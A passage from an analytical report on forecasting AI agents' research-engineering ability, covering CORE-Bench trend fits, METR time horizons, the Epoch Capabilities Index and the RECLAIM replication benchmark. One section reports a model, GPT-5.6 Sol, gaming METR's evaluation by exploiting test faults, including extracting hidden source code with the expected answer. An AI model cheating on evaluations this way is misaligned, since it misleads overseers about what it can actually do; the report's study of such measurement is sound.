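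One successful test would not have proved much. If a forecaster's 95% intervals contain the true score in all $n$ independent tests, the share of scores they capture in the long run could still be as low as $0.05^{1/n}$ (the one-sided 95% confidence bound), which is 5% after one test, 55% after five and 74% after ten. The forecaster should therefore repeat the test for each new model, fitting the curve only to earlier scores. Ten such tests provide less evidence than ten independent ones because successive fits share most of their points. Tests one release ahead also don't show whether the curve predicts scores accurately three years ahead.

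Another weakness of the CORE-Bench test is that nobody could have made the forecast in advance. Anthropic had released the first three models by October 2025, but their Claude Code scores came out in December, together with Opus 4.5's. A forecaster who already knows the result can try several curves and report the one that best predicts it.

Hold-out tests are also worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones when scores are near 100%. Nadgir and colleagues ran five successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on the corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, using the same version of Codex CLI and medium reasoning. The first four scored 84.6%, 87.2%, 94.9% and 97.4%. A logit line through those scores predicts 97.8% for GPT-5.4, and assuming no change predicts 97.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9%, so both methods missed by about one task out of 39, and even a prediction of 100% would have missed by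 only two.

Results on v1.1 are evidence against the slow CORE-Agent forecast, although they can't be added to its series because the tasks and grading changed. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent. At 0.05 logits a month, a model at that level would gain less than two percentage points by February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 solved all 39. If the two models were equally good, all seven tasks on which they differed would favour Opus 4.6 only once in 128 times. With Claude Code the gain was a single task, so here too the speed of progress depended on the software.

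### Choosing the models

The page *CORE-Agent* lists 24 runs of models that developers released between January and November 2025. Fitting a logit line to different selections, by month of release, gives these results:

| Models included | Slope, logits a month | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setters only (3 runs) | 0.29 | March 2026 |
| All models (24 runs) | 0.09 | June 2028 |
| Claude models except Haiku 4.5 (10 runs) | 0.08 | June 2028 |
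| All Claude models (11 runs) | 0.03 | May 2033 |

A record-setter here is the best run of its month, if it also beats every run from earlier months. The three record-setters are DeepSeek R1 (6.7%, January), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (35.6%, February) and Opus 4.1 (51.1%, August). Gemini 2.0 Flash (11.1%) had the highest score for part of February, and including it would raise the slope from 0.29 to 0.31. R1 counts as a record only because it comes first in the list, and removing it would lower the slope to 0.11.

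Keeping only record scores biases the slope upwards in two ways. First, a series of records can never fall, and it has no points for months in which nobody beats the best score. With CORE-Agent, no model beat Opus 4.1's 51.1% between August and November, a pause the record series omits. Second, records tend to include good luck. Suppose developers test 24 equally good models that would average 50% over many runs, and each score has an independent error of 7.5 points. The best of the 24 will then score about 65% on average. As developers test more models, the record keeps rising even if ability stays the same. The real effect is smaller because the models are tested on the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared.

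The record scores on CORE-Bench were also set with different agent software. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives the best score as 21% in 2024 and 78% with a model from late 2025. GPT-4o scored 21% with CORE-Agent, and Opus 4.5 scored 78% with Claude Code. The record rose by 2.55 logits in the 18 months between the two models' releases, or 0.14 a month. When both models use CORE-Agent, the rise is 0.98 logits, or 0.05 a month, so well over half of the apparent trend came with the change of software.

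Including every model biases the slope downward if small, cheap models make up more of the later releases. Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 11.1% in October. Adding this run to the other ten Claude runs moves the forecast by five years. A forecaster interested in the best models should decide in advance to use each developer's most capable model at each date, whether or not it sets a record.

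Models from one family share training data and methods, and often much of their code, so counting them as independent makes the slope look more certain than it is. The 24 CORE-Agent runs cover 17 models from four developers, and 11 of the runs use Claude models. If all 24 runs were independent, the slope of 0.09 would have a standard error of 0.044, just small enough for a 95% interval to exclude zero. If a second run of the same model added no information, the standard error would be about 0.05 and the interval would include zero. Accounting for the similarity between models from the same developer would widen the interval further.

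Mixing families can also shift the slope. If the early points come mainly from a weaker developer and the later ones from a stronger one, the gap between the developers looks like progress over time. Giving each developer its own starting level and fitting a common slope removes this bias if each developer has models at several dates.

### Release date or training compute

Some forecasters put training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, on the horizontal axis instead of the release date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, reports that training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. As long as growth stays that steady, either axis will give much the same forecast. At that rate, the Claude Code slope of 0.24 logits a month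 would correspond to roughly four logits for every tenfold increase in compute.

The forecasts diverge when the growth of compute changes. If it slows from fivefold to twofold a year, the line fitted against release date still rises 2.8 logits a year, while the line fitted against compute rises only 1.2. The release-date forecast is then too optimistic to the extent that compute was driving progress.

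The compute line has the opposite fault, because it credits compute with the gains from better training methods. If growth in compute slows while the methods keep improving, the forecast will be too low. Errors in the compute figures also flatten the slope, and outsiders mostly have to estimate these figures because developers rarely publish them. Fitting to both compute and release date would in principle separate the two effects, but compute and release date have risen too closely together for a short series to do this.

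Release date is the better choice for a single benchmark over a few months. Compute is more useful for a conditional question, such as what would happen if chip supplies limited the next generation of models.

### The case for and against simple extrapolation

Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolation starts from observable data and that similar methods have worked reasonably well elsewhere, for example in predicting Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Several independent trends can also be checked against each other. A simple line is also the practical choice for a short series, because four points are barely enough to fit one, and a curve with more parameters will mostly fit the errors. The line makes a definite prediction that the next release can contradict, while a curve with a free ceiling can be refitted to each new score.

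The main objection to extrapolation is that it assumes the trend will continue, and Ge and colleagues model how that assumption might fail. They treat ability as a product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. While all of them are growing quickly, the product grows exponentially. As each technology matures, the product's growth rate falls, and after the last one matures the product levels off unless a new technology arrives. When they apply the model to language models, base models pass the midpoint of their S-curve in November 2024, and gains from training models to reason step by step keep the overall trend going. On this model, a forecaster who extends the trend is predicting, perhaps without noticing, that another advance of similar size will arrive in time to sustain it.

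This objection is serious for forecasts several years ahead but much weaker for forecasts a few months ahead. The combined model of Ge and colleagues gave about the same forecasts as METR's exponential until early July 2026, about seven and a half months after the last model in the data, so choosing the wrong one would have made little difference to a short-range forecast.

Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which is a further problem for long forecasts. CORE-Bench appeared in 2024, and its maintainers declared it solved in December 2025. A forecast that scores would reach 90% in 2029 assumed the benchmark would stay useful for about five years, which should have looked doubtful from the start. Forecasters also can't borrow a slope from an older benchmark. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to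 over 86% by 2024, according to Sarma and colleagues. That is about 0.04 logits a month, less than a fifth of the Claude Code slope.

Even if the trend continues, a forecast quickly becomes too uncertain to be useful. For the Claude Code series, the formula for the error on a new point gives a standard error of 0.55 logits at the date of the last model, 0.97 six months later and 2.6 two years later. An error of one logit either way around a forecast of 90% covers scores from about 77% to 96%.

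### Which fits are defensible

The right fit depends on the question. The periods in the table are judgements rather than results of a formula. They apply to a series like the CORE-Bench ones, with a handful of models released over six to twelve months.

| Question | Defensible fit | Period ahead |
|---|---|---|
| What will a developer's next model score? | Logit line through that developer's main models, same software and grading, ceiling fixed by an audit | One release, or two at most |
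| When will the best available agent reach a given score? | Logit line through the best system at each date with the software of the time, including dates without a record | No longer than the series itself |
| How fast do models improve apart from their software? | Logit line through each developer's main models with one frozen program | One release; otherwise a description of the past |
| What if the growth of compute slows? | Logits against the logarithm of training compute, with the release-date fit alongside | About a year, for a stated path of compute |
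| Where will scores level off? | Audit of the tasks and grading; a free-ceiling fit only once growth has clearly slowed | Before that, a lower bound at best |

To let readers judge any fit, the forecaster should list the models with their dates and scores, and state the software version, the grading method, the rule for including models, and the ceiling with the reason for choosing it. The forecaster should also give an interval for the slope and a range of dates for the forecast, extending to "never" if the interval includes zero. Alongside the forecast, the forecaster should report the errors of past hold-out predictions, the errors from simply repeating the last score, and the dates from the other reasonable fits.

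For the Claude Code series, a forecast that met these requirements would have reported a gain of 0.24 ± 0.41 logits a month, based on four models from one developer on 45 tasks under the original grading. It would have given April 2026 as the date for a 90% score if the ceiling was 100%, and no date if the ceiling was 82%. It would also have included two caveats: the same method had missed the latest model's score by 15 points, about as much as assuming no progress, and the CORE-Agent scores pointed to 2028 or 2029.

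## Forecasting through many benchmarks or through task length

Four scores on one benchmark leave the slope of a curve very uncertain, as the CORE-Bench example showed. A forecaster can get more data by first placing models on a broader scale, such as a general ability score estimated from many benchmarks, or the length of the tasks a model can complete. Both scales have longer data series than any replication benchmark, and neither stops at 100%. But the forecaster then has to convert from the broad scale back to replication scores, which introduces further errors.

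### From release date to ability to score

A forecast through general ability takes two steps. The forecaster fits a straight line to the ability $z$ of the leading models against their release date $x$, then uses an S-curve to convert ability into a score $y$ on the target benchmark:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Substituting the line into the S-curve gives

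$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = ec\,x + (ed + f).$$

This is a straight line in logits, the same curve a forecaster might fit to the benchmark alone, but the slope $ec$ is estimated from different data. The growth rate $c$ comes from all the leading models, including those nobody tested on the target benchmark, and the conversion $e$ comes from every model with a score on that benchmark, weak or strong.

If the two errors are independent, the relative error in the slope is $\sqrt{r_c^2 + r_e^2}$. For example, a 10% error in the growth rate and a 20% error in the conversion give a 22% error in the slope. The slope fitted to the four Claude Code scores on CORE-Bench Hard had a 40% error.

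*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) describes the two 2024 papers from which the method developed. Owen fitted scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, as a function of training compute. He could predict the average score over many tasks but not the score on a single task. Ruan and colleagues calculated the first principal component of a table of models' benchmark scores, which is the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. It accounted for about 80% of the variance, so they treated it as a measure of general ability. Their method can predict the performance of a new model family only after someone has tested that family on several benchmarks.

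Pimpale and colleagues started from the release date instead, so they could forecast the performance of models that didn't exist yet. To measure ability, they tried both the principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers. Nearly all leading models have an Elo rating, and ratings don't saturate. But a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, which changes as developers release new ones.

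### The back-tests and the forecasts for early 2026

To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next one, then added that group to the data and repeated. The table gives the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points) for the leading models on six benchmarks.

| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
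|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The extra step reduced the error by a quarter to a third when forecasts started from the release date. When they started from compute, going through Elo was the worst of the six methods, so an intermediate measure doesn't always help. The tests also covered short periods, some only two months, and the six benchmarks mostly involved answering questions rather than agent tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence about forecasts of replication scores several years ahead.

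In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo method to forecast agent benchmark scores for January 2026. They predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified with the best public agent software. The best published score in OpenAI's audit a year later was 80.9%, so the forecast was 6 points too high. That is decent compared with assuming no progress from 62.2%, the best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time, which would have missed by almost 19 points.

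Measured in logits, scores rose about two-thirds as much as predicted. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method did not account for models that use more computing power to reason before answering. They had also assumed a ceiling of 100%. If flawed tests lowered the ceiling to about 84%, as OpenAI's audit suggests, no model could have reached the predicted 87% by solving the tasks honestly, even if the ability forecast was accurate.

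They also predicted a score of 54% for a model run with their own simple program, which stopped after 50 messages. Record scores can't test that forecast because they come from much stronger software.

The forecast closest to research engineering was for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks on which a score of 1 matches an expert baseline. Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033 for reaching 1. In a March 2026 post on its modelling choices, METR compares Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass. Opus 4.5 passed 0% to 50% of its attempts on each task, and Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. These results don't show whether 0.73 was right, because a pass rate counts attempts above a threshold and the forecast was for the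 average score, but they suggest that 0.73 was more likely too low than too high.

The track record consists of only one checkable result and one suggestive one. Sarma and colleagues consider the shortage of resolved forecasts a general weakness of AI forecasting, because without resolved forecasts nobody can tell how often a method's intervals contain the actual outcome.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

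Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate ability from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model needs a score on every benchmark, provided that enough models overlap. They assume that model $m$ scores

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

on benchmark $b$, where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ a slope that shows how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Adding a constant to every $C$ and $D$ would change no prediction, and neither would stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, with different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

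On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The fit uses no release dates, so it does not assume this fairly steady rise.

Suppose a replication benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3. A model at GPT-5's level would score 61%, and the leading model a year later would score 89%. If the difficulty were 2.8, the scores would be 39% and 77%. A forecaster may well make this kind of error with a new benchmark. Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them, which makes it hard to tell where the curve will rise.

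The choice of agent software also matters. The logit slopes for CORE-Bench Hard were 0.236 a month with Claude Code and 0.051 with CORE-Agent. If capability grew by 0.55 units a year over that period, $\alpha_b$ was about 5.1 with Claude Code and 1.1 with CORE-Agent. Even a very accurate forecast of general capability would therefore give quite different CORE-Bench forecasts for the two agents.

To test their trend, Ho and colleagues fitted it to models released before September 2024, and it slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult cutoff, just before the first models trained to reason step by step. In the full data, the best-fitting single break in the trend falls in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. But when they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of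 the time on average. A forecaster can reasonably suspect that progress sped up in 2024, but this test alone is not strong evidence.

Ho and colleagues also estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year to the index, a little over half the current rate, though the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5.

### Task length as the scale

A capability of 2.65 has no everyday meaning, and METR's time horizon, measured in skilled human working time, is easier to interpret. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and then tested models on the same tasks. METR models the chance that a model completes a task of length $t$ as

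$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Both are fitted separately for each model. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For Opus 4.6, METR's 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. This implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6, which means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The curve predicts success on about a third of 40-hour tasks and 18% of 160-hour tasks, though METR's collection has no task longer than 30 hours.

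The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR reports on its tracking page that GPT-5, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A laboratory could delegate a good deal of work to such a model if it knew which tasks the model could do reliably.

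The horizon and the capability index are closely related. Ho and colleagues convert one to the other with

$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}\ \text{minutes},$$

which accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5 it gives about 180 minutes, compared with the 214 that METR measured in January 2026. The conversion is sensitive, though. An error of 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by about 45%. For October 2028, Ho and colleagues extrapolate a capability of about 4.4 and report a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. A forecaster who needs a horizon should probably work from METR's data directly.

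### Timing people on replication tasks

To put replication tasks on this scale, researchers would have to measure how long skilled people take to complete each one. PaperBench has human data for only three papers. Those data are scores after 48 hours of work, by which point nobody had finished, so they don't include completion times.

METR typically uses about four human attempts per task. Four 48-hour attempts at each of PaperBench's 20 papers would take 3,840 hours and cost $576,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in a later study of AI and human spending. The participants would probably still be far from finished. Fewer attempts would save money but give less reliable times. In METR's data, 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, while the average of four successful attempts would usually fall within a factor of 1.7.

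PaperBench also gives partial credit, while calculating a time horizon requires scoring each attempt as a success or a failure. Researchers could count a score above, say, 40% as a success and record how long people take to reach it, but the result would depend on the threshold. A low threshold would mostly measure how quickly people write plausible code, and a high one how long they take to reproduce the findings.

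Some papers that take a long time to replicate may not count as long tasks. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. By the same reasoning, a paper with ten unrelated experiments may be ten shorter tasks. Forecasting from task length also requires tasks of many different lengths, but replicating a whole paper nearly always takes days. Researchers could add shorter tasks, such as getting the authors' code to run or rebuilding a single baseline method.

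The study also needs a rule for participants' use of AI. If they may use assistants, as in the PaperBench comparison, people timed later with a newer assistant would finish the same paper faster. The paper would then count as a shorter task, and a model's measured horizon would fall even though the model had not changed.

Even with good data on how long replication tasks take humans, a replication horizon of eight hours wouldn't mean the same as METR's eight hours. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems and concludes that the resulting horizons depend on the human baseline and the type of task. Forecasters could still compare the growth of a replication horizon with METR's trend.

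### How the fitted period changes the date

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend carried over to real work, they expected AI to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times from its updated task collection: 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for those since 2023 and 88.6 days for those since 2024.

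Going from 12 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes

$$\log_2\frac{160}{12} \approx 3.7$$

doublings. Starting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the three rates give 734, 489 and 331 days. The horizon would reach a month in February 2028, June 2027 or January 2027, depending only on which models the forecaster includes in the fit.

The starting value adds more uncertainty. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR also calculated a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 using only the tasks it has kept private. The table shows the number of days from February 2026 until the horizon reaches 160 hours.

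| Starting horizon for Opus 4.6 | Doublings | Rate since 2024 | Rate since 2023 | Rate since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (low end of interval) | 5.0 | 443 | 654 | 983 |
| 7 hours 11 minutes (private tasks) | 4.5 | 397 | 586 | 880 |
| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 3.7 | 331 | 489 | 734 |
| 66 hours (high end of interval) | 1.3 | 113 | 167 | 251 |

The 12-hour estimate includes a correction that METR made to its method on 3 March 2026, but the rates were published earlier and don't include it. The old method wrongly penalised steep curves, which raised the horizons of strong models by up to 20% and tended to lower those of weak ones, so the published rates are a little too fast. Taking 20% off the last model's horizon in a series of six or seven doublings removes about a third of a doubling. The rate since 2024 might therefore slow by around 5%, which is much less than the difference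 made by the choice of period.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. METR's January update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The set of models also changed somewhat, but much of the apparent speed-up came from measuring the same models on different tasks.

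A success rate of 50% may also be too low for a forecast of automation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as reliably completing some half-hour programming tasks, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier but far less than 12 hours. METR's past data suggest that the 80% horizon doubles at the same rates. If so, going from 70 minutes to 160 hours takes 7.1 doublings, and the dates become October 2027, August 2028 and December 2029.

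*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes a similar extrapolation, to a month of 167 hours, and repeats the fit on 10,000 random resamples of the models to get a range of dates. This range reflects how much the choice of models matters but leaves out the uncertainty in METR's tasks, so it is too narrow as a forecast.

### Disputes about the curve

METR's March post compares several other ways of fitting success to task length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The main reason is that models sometimes fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them flatten the whole fitted curve. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered data show better performance,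 and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours.

Another possible curve has a constant half-life, the idea behind *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Here an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task (measured in human time), so

$$p = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, or nearly 4 hours for Opus 4.6. In METR's standard fit, it is little more than 1 hour. With the easy failures removed, the ratio between the two horizons is much closer to the one-third that the half-life model predicts, so part of the disagreement may come from how the logistic curve fits easy tasks.

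The human times are another source of error. METR has measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and relies on estimates for the rest. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones tend to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One of METR's corrections for this lowers the latest horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%. A 30% reduction for only the newest models would delay the forecast date by half a doubling time and also lower the fitted growth rate.

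Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether equal multiples of task length are equal steps in ability. They reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models from 2023 and 2024 were moving through this easier range, so some of the rapid doubling of time horizons in that period may reflect the tasks rather than faster progress.

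Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and their rescaled estimates of general ability are almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's plot therefore seems to track ability well, even if some of the hours on its axis are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian add that nobody knows how difficulty rises with length beyond the longest existing tasks. It could level off again or rise unusually steeply, and a forecast for month-long tasks depends on which.

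Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the plot is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are artificial and the human testers are a small, biased sample. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that its testers lack the background knowledge of someone in the job. These are good reasons not to read a one-month horizon as the ability to do an engineer's job for a month, but they are weaker objections to comparing successive models by their horizons, since a fixed bias in the human times shifts all the horizons alike.

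### When models outgrow the tasks

Claude Mythos Preview has reached 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable range, so the tasks can no longer show whether the fastest of the forecasts above is coming true. The scale has no ceiling in principle, but it is limited in practice because none of the tasks is longer than 30 hours.

Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways and considers none of the results robust.

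| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Days to 160 hours at the rate since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 500 |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 153 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | Already passed |

Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method and the best choice for a series, because a laboratory can't use work that only appears to be finished. But some of those attempts might have succeeded honestly without the fault, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the ones needed to measure a strong model.

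A forecast from a similar trend proved far too low within months, even though the trend was long and drew on many tests. *Think Fast* (2026) measures time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra, released in September 2026, probably reached 15 to 40 minutes on the same tasks. The estimate is rough because Astra nearly saturated those tasks too, but even its low end of 8 minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028.

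The capability index may have changed pace as well. METR spent almost three months studying internal data at Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), capability on the benchmark index Anthropic uses has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If so, a forecast that extended the old trend for a year would have missed almost a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

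This estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with growth otherwise unchanged. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful from the public version, so outsiders can't verify the result.

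Longer tasks are expensive to make, and METR has tried a measure that doesn't need them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on speeding up the training of a small language model, where human work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The measure gives a graded result and could track models well beyond 16 hours of human work, but so far it covers only one optimisation task and has no past results from which to extrapolate a trend.

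### What a general trend can hide

General scales, such as an index of many benchmarks or the length of tasks that agents can complete, give a forecaster far more data and keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate. The replication benchmark's ceiling still applies when the forecaster converts general ability into a score on it. The forecaster must also assume that replication will keep its present relation to general ability. If agents improve quickly at mathematics and short coding tasks but slowly at long, poorly specified experiments, the index will rise steadily and the forecast for replication will be too early.

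Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicts and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Growth rates may also differ between fields. In *Think Fast*, doubling times range from 246 to 387 days by type of task, though the estimates are noisy. Two fields that started level and grew at those rates would differ by a factor of about 2 after two years, and an average over both would not show the level of either one.

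Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such a gap already exists for research. He compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's plot and the capabilities index, and concludes that the extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. His comparison concerns messy work inside companies, so it doesn't show that replication scores lag, but it is a reason not to assume that every kind of research task follows the general trend.

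A forecaster can look for a lag by predicting each model's replication score from its general capability and subtracting the prediction from the actual score. If the differences grow more negative for newer models, replication is falling behind general capability. This takes a fair number of scores. In Ho and colleagues' data, predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. CORE-Agent has 24 runs on CORE-Bench Hard, just under 25, while the PaperBench launch series has only six models.

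Because PaperBench has so few scores, a forecast through general ability is more useful for estimating when models reach a given level of ability than for predicting a replication score. Comparing it with a forecast from the replication scores alone is still useful. If the two dates agree, the forecaster has somewhat more reason to trust them. If the general trend gives a much earlier date, as it would for CORE-Bench with CORE-Agent, replication ability may really lag behind general ability, or the agent software may be unsuitable. Rerunning a few models in better software would help show which.

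## Checking whether replication scores track research engineering

The forecasts so far end in a score or a level of general ability. Using them to forecast research engineering also assumes that models that replicate papers better are better research engineers. Evidence could support this assumption by showing that agents that do well on a benchmark's papers also do well on papers outside it, that models that improve at replication also improve on other engineering tests, and that people finish real work faster with higher-scoring agents.

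### Transfer to new papers

The agents' general level of skill on CORE-Bench carried over to tasks from other fields (CORE-Bench OOD), but the differences between agents did not. Nadgir and colleagues ran 12 Codex CLI agents on both the OOD tasks and the corrected benchmark, v1.1, and the correlation between the two scores was only about 0.06. GPT-5.3-Codex tied for the highest score on v1.1 and GPT-5 had the lowest, yet both solved 17 of the 19 OOD tasks.

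This is weak evidence against transfer because eight of the 12 agents used the same model, GPT-5.4, and scores this close to 100% differ mostly by chance. But a forecast depends on gains in the score, and a saturated benchmark can't show whether gains carry over to new papers.

RECLAIM, which Salunkhe and colleagues published in September 2026, is far from saturated. They sampled 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, kept 100, and sorted these into three tiers by what the authors had released. In the Run tier, the code, data and trained model weights are all available, so the agent only has to run the code. In the Retrain tier, the weights are missing, so the agent must train the model first. In the Reimplement tier, the data are public but there is no code, so the agent must implement the method from the paper's description.

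Salunkhe and colleagues fixed one target result for each paper before any agent started. They chose the experiment that needs the fewest resources but still supports the paper's central claim. For SharpZO, a method for adapting models that link images and text, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. The agent is given this number but has to work out the settings that produce it. For most papers, a reproduction must land within the paper's stated tolerance, or within 5% if it states none. For most of the rest, it must beat a baseline or clear a threshold.

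Each paper comes with a budget of 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours (an H100-hour is one hour on an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre GPU), and the agent decides how to use it.

An LLM auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, then reads the logs and output files, traces every reported number to the run that produced it, and gives a score from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction and 6 or 7 as a partial one. Copying the number from the paper earns a zero. Three people also divided up the 396 runs that started and graded them without seeing the auditor's scores. Measured against their grades, the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts had an F1 of 0.82. If false passes and misses were equally common, about 13 of the 73 reproductions the auditor confirmed would be wrong, and it would have missed about 13 others. Because only one person graded each run, it is unknown how often two people would have agreed.

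| Model | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33 papers) | Reimplement (33 papers) | Average audit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 5.13 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 3.51 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 3.03 |

The best agent in each tier reproduced 41%, 27% and 15% of the papers. These figures are rough because each agent attempted each paper only once, and the 41% is 14 of 34 papers, with a 95% Wilson interval from 26% to 58%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the drop from Run to Reimplement is too large to be due to chance, but the drop from Run to Retrain could be.

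The tiers are about equal in size, which doesn't match the mix of papers at the conference. Among the papers that Salunkhe and colleagues verified, 33% fell in the Run tier, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. Weighting the tiers by these shares raises DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall rate from 27% to about 30%.

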